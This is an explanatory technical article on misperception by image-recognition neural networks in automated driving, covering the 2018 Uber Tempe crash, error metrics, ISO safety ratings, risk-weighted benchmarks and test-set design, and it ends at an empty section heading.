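# Misperception in image-recognition AI for automated driving: finding, testing and reducing the risk

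## Image recognition in a driving system and what counts as a misperception

Image recognition systems for automated driving use neural networks to find pedestrians, vehicles, signs and lanes in images from a car's cameras. A neural network is a program with numerical parameters. Engineers fit these parameters to a large set of labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Other software steers and brakes according to the network's output. A misperception is a difference between that output and the real scene. Most misperceptions are harmless, but a few can cause fatal crashes.

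### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking across a lit four-lane-wide stretch of road, away from any crosswalk, and pushing a bicycle. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, contains the recorded output of Uber's software:

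| Seconds before impact | Sensor and class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar: other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Lidar: vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar: alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar: bicycle | Standing still |
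| 2.5 | Lidar: bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Lidar: other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Lidar: bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software tracked the woman until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The wrong classes mattered because, later in processing, the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed. Without those positions it could not work out her motion, so as she walked across the road it repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either standing still or following the left lane. Even a correct class might not have been enough, because Uber's engineers had made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only from the speed it observed over an unbroken run of "pedestrian" classifications.

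Several other failures were outside the recognition system. Uber had set a one-second delay on emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, and it had ruled out hard braking when that could only reduce the force of an impact, not prevent it. The delay ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond.

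The record of the Tempe crash only loosely supports the common description of it as a failure of image recognition. Every classification in the record came from radar or lidar, not a camera, and the woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact. The crash is much better evidence of how unstable classifications affect the software that depends on them. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have identified her and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That is the company's own figure, and the revision changed the tracking, prediction and braking rules together, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of better recognition.

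### From the camera image to the brakes

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) divides the driving task into perception, decision and operation. Perception begins with the camera, which delivers a grid of pixel values many times a second. For each object it finds in an image, an object detector, usually a neural network, outputs a box around the object, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Tracking software links the boxes that belong to the same object in successive images and works out the object's speed and heading.

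Prediction software then extends each track a few seconds into the future. Planning software chooses a path and a target speed that keep clear of the predicted tracks, and control software turns the plan into commands for the steering and brakes. Errors pass down this chain, though later stages can correct some of them. For example, a tracker can fill the gap when the detector misses a pedestrian in a single image, but not when the detector never reports the pedestrian at all.

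The perception stage can also use radar, which sends out radio waves, and lidar, which sends out laser light. Both measure distance from the time the reflection takes to return. A single camera image does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it, but only the camera records the colour of a traffic light. Uber's test car had eleven cameras, eight radars and one lidar. Its software combined their data, which engineers call sensor fusion, using a rule that favoured some sensors over others and recent observations over older ones. Fusion helps most when the sensors fail for different reasons, but the rule for settling their disagreements can also be wrong.

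### Four kinds of misperception

A false negative, or miss, occurs when the system does not report a real object, such as a child stepping out between parked cars. A false positive occurs when the system reports an object that is not there. For example, it may report the shadow of a bridge as a stopped car, causing the vehicle to brake hard in front of following traffic. In a misclassification, the system finds the object but gives it the wrong class. If it reports a pedestrian as a cyclist, it may predict that the person will move along the lane instead of across it. The last kind is a position error, in which the system reports an object in the wrong place. If it reports a car in the next lane half a lane too far away, the planner may steer the vehicle into a gap that does not exist.

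*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) classifies misperceptions differently. It groups class confusion with phantom objects and adds two categories, delay and blind regions. Both additions fit the four kinds above. Delay causes position errors. At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres a second, so an output half a second old places a standing pedestrian 10 metres too far away. An object inside a blind region is a miss, and the miss will recur for every object in the same spot.

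### Counting the errors

To count misperceptions, evaluators compare the detector's output with ground truth, the reference boxes and classes that people have usually drawn by hand. The two boxes almost never coincide exactly, so evaluators need a rule for when a detection counts as a hit. The usual rule is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the detected box $D$ and the reference box $G$ share, divided by the area they cover together:

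$$IoU = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}$$

Suppose the labelled box around a pedestrian and the detected box are both 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detected one sits 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.6. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give 0.5 and 0.7 as the common thresholds. This detection is a hit at 0.5, but at 0.7 it counts as a false positive and the pedestrian as a miss.

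Evaluators also choose a confidence threshold and discard every box below it. Take an invented test set of 50 pedestrians and 20 cyclists, with the confidence threshold at 0.5:

| Real scene | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as cyclist | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pedestrians | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| 20 cyclists | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| No object there | 3 | 1 | – |

A table of this form is a confusion matrix. Precision is the share of reports that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found:

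$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

For pedestrians, there are 40 true positives (TP). The false positives (FP) are the 2 cyclists and the 3 phantoms, so precision is 40/45, or 0.89. The false negatives (FN) are the 4 pedestrians reported as cyclists and the 6 not reported at all, so recall is 40/50, or 0.80. This definition of "false negative" is broader than the one that matters for driving, because a pedestrian reported as a cyclist still appears in the object list and the planner can avoid her. Unlike precision and recall, the confusion matrix shows these 4 pedestrians separately from the 6 who were not reported.

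Raising the confidence threshold reduces false reports but increases missed pedestrians. At 0.3 the detector in the example might find 44 pedestrians and make 22 false reports (recall 0.88, precision 0.67), while at 0.8 it might find 30 and make one false report (recall 0.60, precision 0.97). Uber's one-second braking delay was a similar tradeoff later in the chain, reducing reactions to false hazards but slowing reactions to real ones.

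Average precision (AP) removes the choice of threshold by taking the area under the curve of precision against recall:

$$AP = \int_0^1 P(R)\,dR$$

With only the three points above, the area is roughly 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.89 + 0.08 × 0.67, or 0.81. Real benchmarks use many more points but choose them differently. KITTI, a well-known driving dataset, samples the curve at eleven recall values, while Waymo's benchmark uses every point, so their scores are not directly comparable. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, and detector papers most often report it first.

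None of these numbers depends on where the missed object was. Gamerdinger and colleagues contrast a pedestrian crossing in front of the car with a vehicle 50 metres behind it driving the other way. Missing the pedestrian could be fatal, while missing the vehicle would have no effect, but each miss lowers recall for its class as much as any other miss in that class.

### Who is driving, and where

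How much a misperception matters also depends on whether a person is supposed to catch it. The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5. According to its chart (SAE, 2022), the person in the driver's seat is still driving at Levels 0 to 2, even with their feet off the pedals. Automatic emergency braking is Level 0, lane centring or adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1, and both together are Level 2. Assembly reported that the 2021 revision named Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems".

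According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), automated driving features at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task, and avoiding crashes is part of their function. A Level 3 traffic-jam feature may still prompt the person to take over. A Level 4 driverless taxi will not do this within its area, and a Level 5 feature could drive everywhere in all conditions.

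Uber's test car had features of both kinds of system, since its software performed every driving task on the route but the company relied on the operator in emergencies. The NTSB reviewed research on this kind of supervision and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as it becomes more reliable. This finding also weakens the assumption behind Level 2, because a driver may be less ready to step in when the detector errs once a month than when it errs every day.

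The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers design a driving system, such as road types, speeds, weather and times of day. Uber limited its Tempe tests to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph, roads other than highways, and weather without heavy rain or snow. The software enforced the map boundary, but the operator had to judge the weather. Uber set no limit on lighting, so a person crossing mid-block at night was within the domain. Its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing this way. After an ODD is defined, someone still has to check that the recognition system can cope with everything it includes.

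### Hazards without a fault

Uber's software recorded no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash. Traditional automotive safety engineering is of little help in such cases because its main standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken circuit or a programming fault, and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers systems that behave dangerously without such faults. Its examples include a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, and it identifies machine learning as an area where the problem is especially serious.

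The standard's causal model starts with a functional insufficiency. This can be a gap in the specification, where the engineers did not provide for a situation, or a performance limit, where the system does the intended job but not well enough. An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, such as low sun, activates it and produces hazardous behaviour. Harm follows only if the traffic situation allows it and nobody regains control in time.

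ISO gives the example of a Level 2 highway system with a camera that monitors the driver. One triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path. For harm to occur, the driver must also be inattentive, and a second triggering condition must stop the camera from detecting this. The Tempe crash fits this model well, although NTSB did not use ISO's terms. The system had no provision for mid-block crossings, which was a gap in the specification, and its classification was unstable, which was a performance limit. A woman pushing a bicycle across the road was the triggering condition that activated both.

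### Three kinds of safety benchmark

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association cites an estimate that a developer would have to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate safety with 95% confidence. The developer would have to start again after every modification to the system. Safety benchmarks replace this driving with a fixed set of test cases and a score or pass criterion that reflects harm.

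The type of measure that takes the least work is a risk-weighted score for a model. It is calculated on recorded or simulated scenes with known ground truth, and it gives an error more weight when the object is close to the car's path or when a collision would injure someone badly. The score of Gamerdinger and colleagues is one example. Developers can recalculate such a score after every change to the network, but it measures the detector's output, not whether the car would have braked.

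Scenario benchmarks test how an automated vehicle drives. Each scenario specifies the road, the other road users and their movements, and the evaluator checks whether the vehicle avoids a collision. The Japanese framework builds on a United Nations principle that automated vehicles must not cause injury accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An accident counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it. Most scenario tests run in simulation, so the reliability of their results is limited by how accurately the sensors are simulated.

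Track tests use a real vehicle and a dummy, so they test the whole system from the lens to the brakes. The British organisation Thatcham Research restaged the Tempe crash with a standard 2017 XC90 at the original speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. With its factory emergency braking switched on, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed markedly before hitting it. Track tests can cover only a few such situations, and a manufacturer that knows them in advance can tune a car to pass.

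## Ranking misperceptions by the harm they can cause

A confusion matrix shows how many errors of each type occur, but not which types are most dangerous. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, already gives carmakers a method for ranking hazards. The method's three ratings also work for misperceptions.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers rate hazardous events. A hazardous event is a particular failure in a particular driving situation, such as a car not braking for a pedestrian ahead of it on a city street. Severity is how badly the event could injure someone, exposure is how likely the driving situation is, and controllability is how easily the people involved could still prevent the harm. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list these classes:

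| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | – | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
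| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. Developers must meet stricter requirements at higher levels. Events below level A get the label QM, for quality management, meaning a company's ordinary quality processes are enough. The standard has a lookup table for the 36 combinations of classes from 1 upwards, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. Of the 36 combinations, one is level D and 18 are QM.

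Exposure describes how often cars meet a situation, regardless of the detector's error rate there. A car that often has pedestrians in front of it has a high exposure even if its detector almost never misses one. Evaluators use the ratings to identify the errors that matter most, and then have to measure how often the detector makes them.

Controllability depends on who is driving. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian in everyday city driving, with severity 3 and exposure 4. In a Level 2 car, an evaluator might assume the driver is watching and can normally brake in time, which gives controllability 2 and level C. In a driverless taxi, nobody can reach a brake pedal, so controllability is 3 and the same failure is level D. Abbaspour and colleagues expect increasing automation to move some systems to higher levels for this reason.

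The rating can also understate the risk while a person is still in the driver's seat. For example, an evaluator who assumed the operator of Uber's test car would pay attention would have made this error.

### When a QM rating hides a hazard

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that AI components rated QM, especially those used in perception, can still be unsafe and need further safety analysis. Their example is a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Perception software checks whether the car is on a suitable road. In their scenario, the car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to one. The software wrongly places it on the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves the lane and hits something.

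The authors rate this event at severity 2, exposure 2 and controllability 2. The sum is 6, so the event is QM under ISO 26262, and their analysis gives the reason that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards without a fault, has a different test. Exposure plays no part in it, and any hazard with severity and controllability both above zero requires an assessment of the residual risk. The same event with the same ratings therefore needs no special safety measures under one standard and a further assessment under the other. (The paper sometimes has "or" in place of "and" in this condition, but the worked example uses "and", which makes more sense because a hazard that injures nobody needs no such assessment.)

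The example is invented, and its residual risk is assumed to be unacceptable rather than measured, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. The QM rating also depends on an optimistic view of the driver. The paper acknowledges that drivers may not know the conditions for safe activation. If that makes the event difficult to control, the controllability rating rises to 3 and the event becomes level A. The problem in this example may therefore come partly from a doubtful rating and only partly from a gap between the standards.

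Their general point still holds. A malfunction can be rated QM even if it could cause injuries that a person may not survive, as long as the situation is rare enough or the driver can usually react. A QM rating also applies to malfunctions, while most misperceptions happen in software and hardware that work as designed. A list of dangerous misperceptions should therefore include those of QM components.

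### The NII benchmark

ISO 26262 ratings apply to events involving a whole vehicle. A developer who has just retrained a network needs a faster check, preferably one that uses the confusion matrix. *Techniques for Effectively and Efficiently Mitigating Risks by Misperception of Image Recognition*, a 2023 press release from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), describes a prototype of such a check. A working group that included practitioners from automotive companies defined the benchmark, which sorts 12 types of misperception into three risk levels and combines them into one risk score.

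The institute's researchers used the benchmark to evaluate a method of DNN repair, which changes selected parameters of a trained network to remove chosen errors. Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues report in *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, the conference paper on this method, that the project's automotive partners supplied the risk levels. Ishikawa (石川) and Arcaini (2023) explain in *深層ニューラルネットワークに対する分散型修正技術 DistrRep*, a short Japanese account of the same work, that evaluators are meant to measure a separate error rate for each type of error, such as pedestrians classified as bike riders, and then combine the rates into one score that accounts for the size of each risk.

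The press release gives two examples of misperception types, a person classified as a rider and a train classified as a bus. Neither it nor the Japanese account lists all 12 types, their levels or the weights. The Japanese account refers readers to the conference paper for the formal definitions.

A project poster gives a better idea of how the group reasoned from an error to a risk level. Ishikawa, Yoshioka (吉岡) and colleagues (2023), in *eAIプロジェクト 自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術*, print two sample entries from a benchmark that they drew up with carmakers and safety experts:

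| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Pedestrian classified as bike rider | Bike rider classified as pedestrian |
| Scene | Pedestrian in front of the car | Another vehicle close behind the car |
| Hazard | Car hits the pedestrian without braking | Needless braking leads to a rear-end crash |
| Risk level | 5 | 3 |
| Measured error rate | 4% | 35% |
| Acceptable? | Yes | No |

The samples include a level 5, so they do not use the prototype's three-level scale. They are still useful because each entry connects an error to a scene and a hazard before it assigns a level. The two errors are opposites, and an accuracy score would treat them alike. The entries also separate the risk level from the error rate. The more dangerous error passes because it is rare, while the less dangerous one fails because it happens about a third of the time.

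The level given to the first entry depends on the rest of the car's software. Many planners would brake for a bike rider as well as for a pedestrian. The car fails to brake only if its software expects the supposed rider to move out of the way, or loses track of the person when the class changes, as Uber's software did. The same error could therefore deserve level 5 in one car and a much lower level in another, so engineers should recheck the levels when they change the prediction or planning software.

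The evaluation of the repair method also left out some of the most dangerous errors. Ishikawa and Arcaini report that the researchers cut individual objects out of images in an existing driving dataset and had the network classify them. Because the network always received an object and only had to name it, misses, false positives and position errors could not occur.

### Combining the levels into one score

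The simplest way to combine risk levels is to give each level a weight $w$, multiply it by the number of errors $n$ at that level, and add the results:

$$R = w_{high}\,n_{high} + w_{medium}\,n_{medium} + w_{low}\,n_{low}$$

A lower score means less risk. The models and weights in the following example are invented. Models A and C each make 200 errors on the same test set. Model B is a new version of A that makes one more high-risk error and 11 fewer low-risk errors.

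| Model | High-risk errors | Medium-risk errors | Low-risk errors | Score with weights 10/3/1 | Score with weights 20/3/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 120 | 500 | 700 |
| B | 21 | 60 | 109 | 499 | 709 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 170 | 470 | 770 |

With weights of 10, 3 and 1, model C looks safer than A, even though it makes 50% more high-risk errors. If the high-risk weight rises above 13 and the other two stay the same, A looks safer, so the choice between the models depends on the weights.

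Risk levels alone cannot determine the weights, because they only put errors in order. Level D is worse than level A, but ISO 26262 does not define how many times worse. A weight adds that ratio. Choosing weights of 10 and 1 means treating one high-risk error as exactly as bad as ten low-risk errors. Few people would agree with that if a high-risk error could kill a pedestrian and a low-risk error could at worst cause a minor injury, unless the low-risk error were also much more likely to cause harm. In principle, the weight should be the probability that the error leads to harm multiplied by the severity of that harm, but for most types of misperception, evaluators have only rough estimates of both.

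Evaluators must also decide whether to add up error counts or error rates. Suppose a test set contains 5,000 pedestrians and 50 trains, and the network gets 10% of each wrong. That makes 500 pedestrian errors and 5 train errors, so trains hardly affect a sum of counts. In a sum of rates, as in the NII project, the two types count equally before weighting. The advantage of rates is that the score doesn't depend on how many trains happened to be in the test set. But cars meet pedestrians far more often than trains, so the weights then have to include how often cars encounter each type.

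### Who should set the weights

The people who build a car know best how its software will respond to a misclassified object, which is a good reason to involve them, as the NII project did when its automotive partners supplied the risk levels. They also have an interest in the result. In the poster's two examples, the first error injures a pedestrian and the second injures people in cars. A carmaker's customers are the people in cars, who feel every needless stop, so it has a commercial reason to weight false braking more heavily than a pedestrian would.

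The National Institute of Informatics also planned industrial demonstrations that would reflect each company's own policies on automated driving. A company can use its own weights to compare this month's network with last month's, but such weights are unsuitable for comparing two companies, because each could choose weights under which its own network does well. A regulator or an independent test organisation should set common weights for comparisons between companies and publish them before testing. Evaluators should also report how far the weights can change before the ranking changes. In the example, "C is safer if the high-risk weight is below 13" is less misleading than "C scores 470".

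### A separate limit for each type

A single score can also hide an extra dangerous error. With the first set of weights, model B scores one point better than A because 11 fewer low-risk errors outweigh one more that could kill someone. Doubling the high-risk weight makes B score worse than A, but 21 fewer low-risk errors would then be enough to outweigh the extra dangerous one. At any finite weight, a large enough reduction in low-risk errors has the same effect.

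Such trades could be justified if the weights matched the expected harm, because low-risk errors can still cause harm and a lower score would then mean fewer people hurt. But nobody knows the weights that accurately. Low-risk errors are also often the most numerous, so a developer trying to lower the score may find it easiest to work on those and leave the rare lethal ones alone.

The alternative is a separate limit for each type or level. Suppose the evaluator allows at most 25 high-risk, 70 medium-risk and 180 low-risk errors. Model A passes and model C fails, whatever its total. Model B also passes because its 21 high-risk errors are below the limit of 25, so a developer who wants to catch this kind of regression needs another rule that no high-risk type may get worse. The poster takes the same approach, with a separate verdict for each entry. *機械学習を用いたシステムの高品質化・実用化を加速する "Engineerable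 AI"技術の開発*, Ishikawa's final report on the project to March 2025, describes a later evaluation that also took this approach, with 16 separate misclassification measures. The researchers improved more than half of them while keeping to the required constraints. A developer can combine the two methods by using limits to reject unsafe models and a weighted score to choose among those that pass.

Setting the limits takes judgement too. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend working backwards from an acceptable rate of harm, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. ISO 21448 allows developers to justify such a target by, for example, showing that the system is at least as safe overall as what it replaces, or reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They can also use positive risk balance, which requires the safety benefits to outweigh any new risks. It has the same weakness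 as a weighted sum, because a car could injure fewer people in total while hitting more cyclists.

The paper's limits for the hands-off feature show why the wording of a limit matters. The software must judge correctly at least 99% of the time whether the car is on a suitable road, and it must make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It makes this judgement at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors in that time, so the second condition is far stricter. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one in 1,000 kilometres. This meets the target of one undesired event per million kilometres only if no more than one error in a thousand leads to such an event. The paper gives these figures as an illustration, and a real developer would need evidence for that last ratio.

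Separate limits also need a lot of test data. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 independent examples for each type, with no errors. Adding limits also makes a good model more likely to fail one by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of the 12 limits through bad luck, and the results are independent, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one.

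## Building a test set that can reveal dangerous errors

A limit such as "no more than 1% of pedestrians missed" means little if the test images show only adults in daylight. Developers can rank the possible errors by harm and use that ranking to decide what the images must contain. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends specifying the data before collecting them, whereas machine learning researchers usually start from data that already exist.

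### From a ranked error to test conditions

Take the error "pedestrian in the car's path, not reported". Its likelihood depends on how large the person appears in the image, how well lit and how visible they are, and what the weather does to the view. A developer can divide each of these properties into ranges, as in this invented scheme for a city car:

| Property | Ranges |
|---|---|
| Object type | Pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist, car, truck |
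| Distance | Under 15 m, 15–30 m, 30–60 m, over 60 m |
| Lighting | Day, low sun, night |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Visible part of the object | Over 80%, 40–80%, under 40% |

The distance ranges should reflect the car's stopping distance. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts after one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop. If it first detects a pedestrian at 20 metres, it cannot stop in time, and a score averaged over all distances would hide this.

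The scheme has 720 combinations. Ordinary driving produces thousands of examples of a few combinations and none of many others. Collecting 300 examples of each, roughly the number needed to check a 1% limit, would take 216,000 separate encounters. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, proposes combining an analysis of how AI failures lead to harm with a description of how likely each condition is in the operational design domain. The aim is to leave few unsafe situations unexamined while keeping testing manageable. For a high-risk error, developers might test every combination of distance, lighting and visibility. For a low-risk error, they might only cover every pair of values at least once, which takes a few dozen combinations instead of 720.

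Such a test set contains far more rare conditions than ordinary driving, so its overall miss rate does not predict the rate on the road. To estimate that rate, evaluators weight the miss rate $p_c$ in each condition by the share $q_c$ of real encounters that happen in it:

$$p_{road} = \sum_c q_c\,p_c$$

Suppose a detector misses 4% of pedestrians at night and 0.5% by day. A test set with equal numbers of each gives an overall miss rate of 2.25%. If a fifth of real encounters happen at night, the rate on the road is 1.2%. The share of encounters at night also varies by place and season, and the National Academies suggest keeping risk below the tolerable level across a range of such distributions of conditions.

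Developers also need to define a miss before anyone draws the reference boxes. If a parked van hides all but a pedestrian's head, some annotators will label her and others won't. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists the choices that affect the number of misses counted, including the labelling policy, the treatment of hidden objects, the area that matters for safety and the rule for matching boxes. Two teams that make these choices differently can report different miss rates for the same detector.

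### Unequal detection of people

"Pedestrian" is too broad a category for a safety test. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, labelled pedestrians in a US driving dataset by skin tone and found that the detectors they tested performed worse on people with darker skin. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, compared eight research detectors and found a larger problem with age, with a miss rate about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. An early version of the paper (2023) also reported a gap of about 7.5 points between people with lighter and darker skin.

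Part of the gap for children may come from their size, because a child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. Comparing children and adults of equal height in the image would help isolate this cause. But the comparison at equal distance matters more for safety, since the car needs the same distance to stop for either. Both studies used publicly available detectors, not the software in production cars. A newer detector can have a higher average score without narrowing the gap, so developers need to measure the gap again for each model.

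### What the public datasets contain

Most published detector scores come from a few public datasets:

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| KITTI (2012) | Drives around Karlsruhe, Germany, mostly in clear daylight |
| BDD100K (2018) | 100,000 dashcam clips from the US, with labels for weather and time of day |
| nuScenes (2019) | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, including rain and night |
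| Waymo Open Dataset (2019) | Over 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from several US cities, by day and night |
| CODA (2022) | About 1,500 scenes with rare objects, such as animals or debris on the road |

Even a large dataset can contain very few examples of a vulnerable group. Kento Tanaka's doctoral thesis, *自動運転システムの画像認識処理を対象とした形式仕様記述言語BBSLと機能テストの提案* (田中, 2025), analyses a sample of 1,983 Waymo images. The sample contains 34,846 cars, 6,169 pedestrians and 31 cyclists. A detector could find all 31 cyclists and still have a true miss rate of about 9%.

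Researchers built CODA to address the shortage of rare objects in test sets. In its 2022 evaluation, standard detectors trained on large driving datasets had an average recall of no more than 12.8% on these objects. Other test sets add artificial blur, noise, fog or snow to ordinary photographs, usually at a few fixed intensities. None of the datasets in the table rates its scenes by possible harm. The National Academies want public datasets that do this, and found that few exist for any safety-critical use.

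### How many cases are enough

Suppose a detector finds all $n$ pedestrians in a test. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the miss rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero misses in 3,000 cases therefore give a bound of about 0.1%. A single miss would raise it to about 0.16%.

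Successive video images are not independent, however. If a detector misses a man because his dark coat blends into a hedge, it will probably miss him in the next image too. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 100 encounters of 30 images each. A standard correction reduces the number of cases according to the number of images per encounter, $m$, and the correlation between results within an encounter, $\rho$:

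$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation within an encounter | Effective number of cases | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

A test with no misses can thus support a bound of either 0.1% or 3%. Without misses, evaluators can't estimate the correlation, so the cautious choice is to count encounters, which gives the 3% bound. They could also define a miss as a failure to report someone for, say, half a second, because the car's tracking software can fill shorter gaps.

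Simulators make independent cases easier to obtain. *Lumos* (2025) describes using simulated driving scenes to test vision-language models, which are networks that answer questions about images. The researchers drew 200 samples for each of six combinations of driving task and weather. Even with no failures, 200 samples only show that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. But to compare two groups, evaluators need about 1,100 independent people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 2% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level.

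### Raising the intensity until the detector fails

A test at one intensity of fog shows how often a detector fails there, but not how thick the fog must be before it fails. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, look for this point. They start with a clear photograph $x$ and record the output $M(x)$ of detector $M$. Image-processing software, $\phi$, then adds an artificial condition such as fog at intensity $i$, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the maximum), in steps of 0.025. The first failure coefficient (FFC) is the lowest intensity at which the output changes:

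$$FFC_\phi(x,M) = \min\{\,i : M(x) \not\sim M(\phi(x,i))\,\}$$

Two outputs count as the same if the class is identical and the boxes overlap by more than a chosen amount. The average first failure coefficient (AFFC) is the mean over all photographs in the test set $T$:

$$AFFC_\phi(T,M) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} FFC_\phi(x,M)$$

The test set had 100 photographs, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, a general image dataset. Over seven conditions, Faster R-CNN averaged 71.9%, YOLOv11s 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and Detectron2 39.6%. (Detectron2 is a software library that itself includes versions of Faster R-CNN, so its name does not identify a particular network.) The results for the two YOLO detectors show how much an overall average can hide:

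| Condition | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Brightness | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |

The newer model was slightly better in five conditions and worse in snow and shadow. In a second experiment, on detectors for a racing car, extra training raised the average from 83.9% to 89.6% but lowered the result in snow. A developer who looked only at the average would miss such a drop.

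The measure works well for comparing detectors, but Pettersen and Zhu also treat it as a safety limit. They conclude from Faster R-CNN's AFFC of 0.70 in fog that relying on this detector becomes dangerous above 70% intensity. An average can't justify that limit, because the detector could fail on half the photographs at 40% and on the other half at 100%, and the average would still be 70%. They report a large spread, with a standard deviation of 25.1 percentage points for Detectron2 in fog, and suggest taking it into account. The intensity at which the first 1% of images fail would be a better basis for a limit, but 100 photographs are far too few to estimate it.

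Another problem is that the method compares each output with the detector's own output on the clear photograph, not with ground truth. It therefore never counts a pedestrian whom the detector misses in clear weather as a failure, and it counts a wrong classification as robust if it does not change. The experiment also used only the best-recognised object in each image, so a nearby truck could keep the score high even if the detector no longer found a distant child.

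The intensities have no physical units either, so setting an operating limit with them requires knowing what 70% fog means in metres of visibility. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge this. They also note that the simulated snow sharply reduced confidence at the first 2.5% step, after which confidence gradually recovered. Because of this recovery, a binary search could miss an early failure in simulated snow. If failures always continued once they had begun, a binary search would find the first one in about six tests instead of up to 41.

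### Testing against a driving rule

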